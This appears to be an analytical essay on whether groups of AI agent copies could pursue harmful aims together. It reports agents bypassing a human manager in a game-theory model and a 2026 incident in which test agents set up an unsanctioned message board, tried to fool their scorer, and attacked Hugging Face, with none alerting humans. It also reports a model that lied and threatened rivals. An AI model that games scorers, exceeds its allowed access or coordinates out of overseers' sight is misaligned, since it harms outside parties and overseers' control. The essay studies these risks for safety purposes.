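A large team can succeed even when its agents depend on each other's work. The first Fermat proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which rested on others, and it worked because an agent could rely on another's result without understanding or trusting it. In the game and the Village, agents had to judge for themselves whether a colleague's contribution was any good. The SQLite teams fall between these cases. They could not see the tests that Cursor used to grade them, but they had a precise description of how every command should behave, and the redesigned team lost much less work to conflicts.

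People also did more in the successful projects than one might guess from the number of agents. They chose goals that were already precisely defined, and most of them started from a plan or specification that other people had written. When early teams of agents failed, engineers studied what had gone wrong and rebuilt the harness.

The public accounts make it hard to estimate how reliable any of these teams are. Cursor and Carlini give costs in dollars. Anthropic reports that the first Fermat run produced about six billion output tokens but gives no price, and it says that a number of early attempts failed but not how many. The second run produced about two billion output tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting the text that 1,000 agents read. Anthropic gives no costs for the 12-hour games.

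Companies also choose which projects to announce, so a team that succeeds once in ten runs can produce the same announcement as one that succeeds every time. This is less of a concern for the Fermat's Last Theorem project than for the others, because two teams with different tools, sizes and models both finished it, although the second could build on some of the first team's results.

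## Whether unreliable copies could pursue one aim together

People chose the goal of every one of those projects. The safety worry concerns a group of copies with an aim that nobody gave it. Researchers call an agent *misaligned* if it pursues an aim its developers did not intend. The many ways in which teams fail suggest a reassuring argument about misaligned groups:

1. A single agent makes too many mistakes to carry out a long harmful plan.
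2. Copies of that agent make the same mistakes.
3. Working together adds further failures, such as lost information, premature agreement and conflict.
4. A misaligned group of copies is therefore unlikely to be capable enough to be dangerous.

Studies of shared errors support the second premise, and studies of handoffs, hidden profiles and debates support the third. The first premise needs separate evidence, and the conclusion may not follow even if all three premises are true.

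### Consistent errors and random ones

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time, and split the error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error due to variance.

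Suppose two agents each write the same program many times, each version is run on ten tests, and both agents fail 30% of the tests overall. One agent fails the same three tests every time, as if it had the wrong specification, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other fails each test in 30% of its versions, as if it were careless. Its average score on each test is 0.7, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Its incoherence is therefore 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.7.

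Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The difficulty of longer tasks does not fully explain this, because long runs were more incoherent than short runs on the same question, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

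The study measured errors against right answers, so it provides little evidence about aims. Unreliable copies could still share an aim, just as a poor archer's arrows scatter around one target. Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more important to study *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and they do not conclude that misalignment is harmless.

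A group may also cancel out its members' random errors. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduced incoherence. If copies shared an unintended aim and made mostly random mistakes in pursuing it, voting would remove many of the mistakes and keep the aim. Voting can be very effective when steps are small and answers are easy to compare, as in the million-move puzzle. The reassuring argument is therefore strongest for harmful plans that do not divide into such steps.

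### Harm that needs little teamwork

Coordination failures limit a group only if its work needs coordination. Searching software for flaws mostly does not, and an attacker can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so even a very unreliable agent may succeed if it tries often. But failed attempts can alert a defender, and the formula for redundancy does not account for this.

People have already divided harmful work in this way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless one by one, and other copies of Claude carried them out. Together the copies did damage that none would have recognised from its own part, but the aim came from the hackers.

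Copies could also do harm together without any plan. Anderson argues that an agent may behave well in most situations and badly in one, and that its copies will probably behave badly in the same one. The trigger might be something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, or an idea that spreads from agent to agent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each misbehaves on one day in a thousand. If they do so independently, about one copy misbehaves each day, and the company can deal with it. If they all react to the same trigger, all 1,000 misbehave on the same day, which could overwhelm the company's defences.

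Anthropic saw a small case of this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does. Agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards. Acting alike removes the need for a plan, but it can also leave the whole group worse off.

Nobody has measured how strongly misbehaviour is correlated between copies in real use. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found developers can currently limit the spread of bad behaviour from agent to agent easily. Triggers that copies share are harder to rule out, and a monitor that is itself a copy may react to them too. Anderson therefore recommends monitors built on a different model, ideally from a different family.

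### Safe members in an unsafe group

Developers usually test one agent at a time, assuming that a group of safe agents is safe. Reid and colleagues reject this assumption even for organisations that control every agent. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Anderson quotes, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents may develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

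Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved a result of this kind for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. It is corrigible if

u(wait) ≥ max{u(act), u(off)}

where u is the payoff the agent expects. The agent does not know whether its action will do good. The human does, but sometimes chooses wrongly. If the agent's belief about the payoff follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when

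|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how often the human errs. An uncertain agent defers, and a confident one does not.

Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either. Each agent expects that, if run alone, its own campaign would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. If both run, the firm gets 40% of the first campaign's result plus 60% of the second's. With σ and β both set to 1, an agent should wait whenever μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Since 0.48 is within that range, each agent is corrigible when the other is switched off. The table gives the payoffs the first agent expects.

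| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent asks the manager only if the second has scrapped its campaign. Otherwise it launches, because asking would let the manager run only the second agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second does better by launching too (0.10 for launching, 0.03 for asking). The only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager, although neither wants to escape control.

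The margins are tiny, and 0.48 lies just inside the corrigible range. The effect could also arise between two copies with identical beliefs. Suppose each expects its action to earn 0.40, with a bonus of 0.15 if both act. Each would wait if alone, but an agent that expects the other to act values its own action at 0.55 and acts too. If payoffs are added together, the group is corrigible exactly when its members are, but Agrawal and colleagues found that this equivalence fails for many other ways of combining payoffs.

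The model has two agents that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, and it does not describe how language models actually decide. Communication could help the agents agree either to wait or not to wait.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own way to communicate and attacked another company. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed.

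On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software service that all the agents could reach. Others found it and replied, and the service became a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that by July 13 about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents got into parts of its production systems and downloaded private code and data.

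These agents created their own roles because nobody had assigned them any. An agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, divided the work into projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents adopted words for claiming a resource, asking others to wait and objecting to a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Several gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the rest, sometimes under pressure from other agents.

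Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached results that one long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they could not test this because they had no access to the main model.

The coordination was spontaneous only in the sense that nobody told the agents to use the board. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that agents had left notes for one another in shared systems during training, and that training had sometimes reinforced this. Agents had already built another message board in May.

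### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to pass their tests by fooling the automatic scorer. The agents had quickly found a way to work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classed 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. It judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. These two motives are hard to separate, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's report describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to steal solutions.

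The agents were wrong to believe that a scorer was reading their transcripts. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of copies attacked a company because of a shared mistake, and the records contain no evidence that the attack gained them anything that helped them fool the scorer. This supports the premise that copies share errors but undermines the conclusion that such a group is harmless.

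More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack, although many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another refused to join, and one blocked a plan to email a researcher for access. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Anderson points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents inclined to misbehave more than it changed how they behaved.

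OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dated from July 7 or later. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read the records. They caught errors in these agents' work and suspect that it made the group in the incident seem better coordinated than it was. They did not study how the group's behaviour arose in training or whether the group would have gone further in other circumstances. Many of its agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them, so nobody knows what the group would have done next. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator calls the incident a major warning shot.

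### Failed coordination in a misaligned group

The agents on the board had many of the same problems as ordinary teams. One asked the others to wait, then found that somebody had overwritten its work. Another gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents used very few observations to predict when their systems would restart, and the prediction failed. One agent volunteered to try to force a restart and ended its own run.

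A group with an unintended aim is still prone to these failures. Its members can still leave facts out of their messages, and copies that all misread a system the same way will still misread it when they attack it. But agents on the board also corrected some mistakes. They quickly disproved the restart prediction, and after the volunteer disappeared they warned everyone not to repeat the test. A group that can try things and see whether they work has a rough form of the exact check that helps software teams.

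Poor coordination can itself be harmful. In an earlier round of tests, heavy traffic from the agents made the shared software service unavailable late on July 4. When Anthropic gave copies contradictory orders, they sabotaged one another without any common aim, and Anthropic's job-queue agents flooded a system that all of them needed. Poor coordination can also expose a group. The July 4 outage set off an alert, and OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They repaired it, but those in charge did not realize how significant the agents' messages were, and the tests resumed on July 7.

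Anderson expects such groups to tend towards more ambitious aims than their members. An agent with a large aim is more likely to need help and so to recruit others. Ambitious aims may also spread more within a group, and groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be more persistent. Anderson calls the July incident mixed evidence. The agents looked for one another mainly because they were stuck, as the argument predicts, but the group kept to the modest aim of passing its tests. Larger aims would also require longer plans, which are more easily damaged by lost information and conflict.

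### From helpful teams to misaligned ones

Most measurements of team failure come from commercial frameworks whose agents are trying to do what a user asked. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues likewise focused their risk analysis more on unreliability than on deception, and they expected most risks at the time to come from agents that were not capable enough.

Some weaknesses of helpful teams may not appear in other settings. In hidden-profile tests, agents rarely ask what the others know, but agents on the board posted about 19,000 questions and requests in less than a week. An agent with an impossible task knows that it is missing something, whereas a member of a hidden-profile group has no sign that it is. Agreeableness may also have a different effect. It makes agents abandon right answers in a debate, but on the board it probably helped to draw them into an attack they had recognised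 as out of bounds.

The average success rates that benchmarks usually report are also a poor measure of danger, because an attacker may need only one success, and the most capable group that forms matters more than the typical one. The board attracted only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

Other differences make a misaligned group less capable than a commercial team. The Fermat agents had a fast shared record their developers had built, while the agents on the board had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to send it. The agents on the board often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but seldom about hiding from people, so the incident shows little about how well a group could coordinate while hiding from human overseers. OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards for the test. In preliminary experiments afterwards,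 it found that the instructions and harness of its commercial coding tool could cut attacks on infrastructure during these tests to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions it uses for research models.

Newer models lose less when they share a task, as measured by the collaboration tax, so the third premise is becoming weaker. Much depends on how companies train agents to interact. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. Training for competition has different risks. After Anthropic trained a model to resist hostile agents and to run a business, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8.
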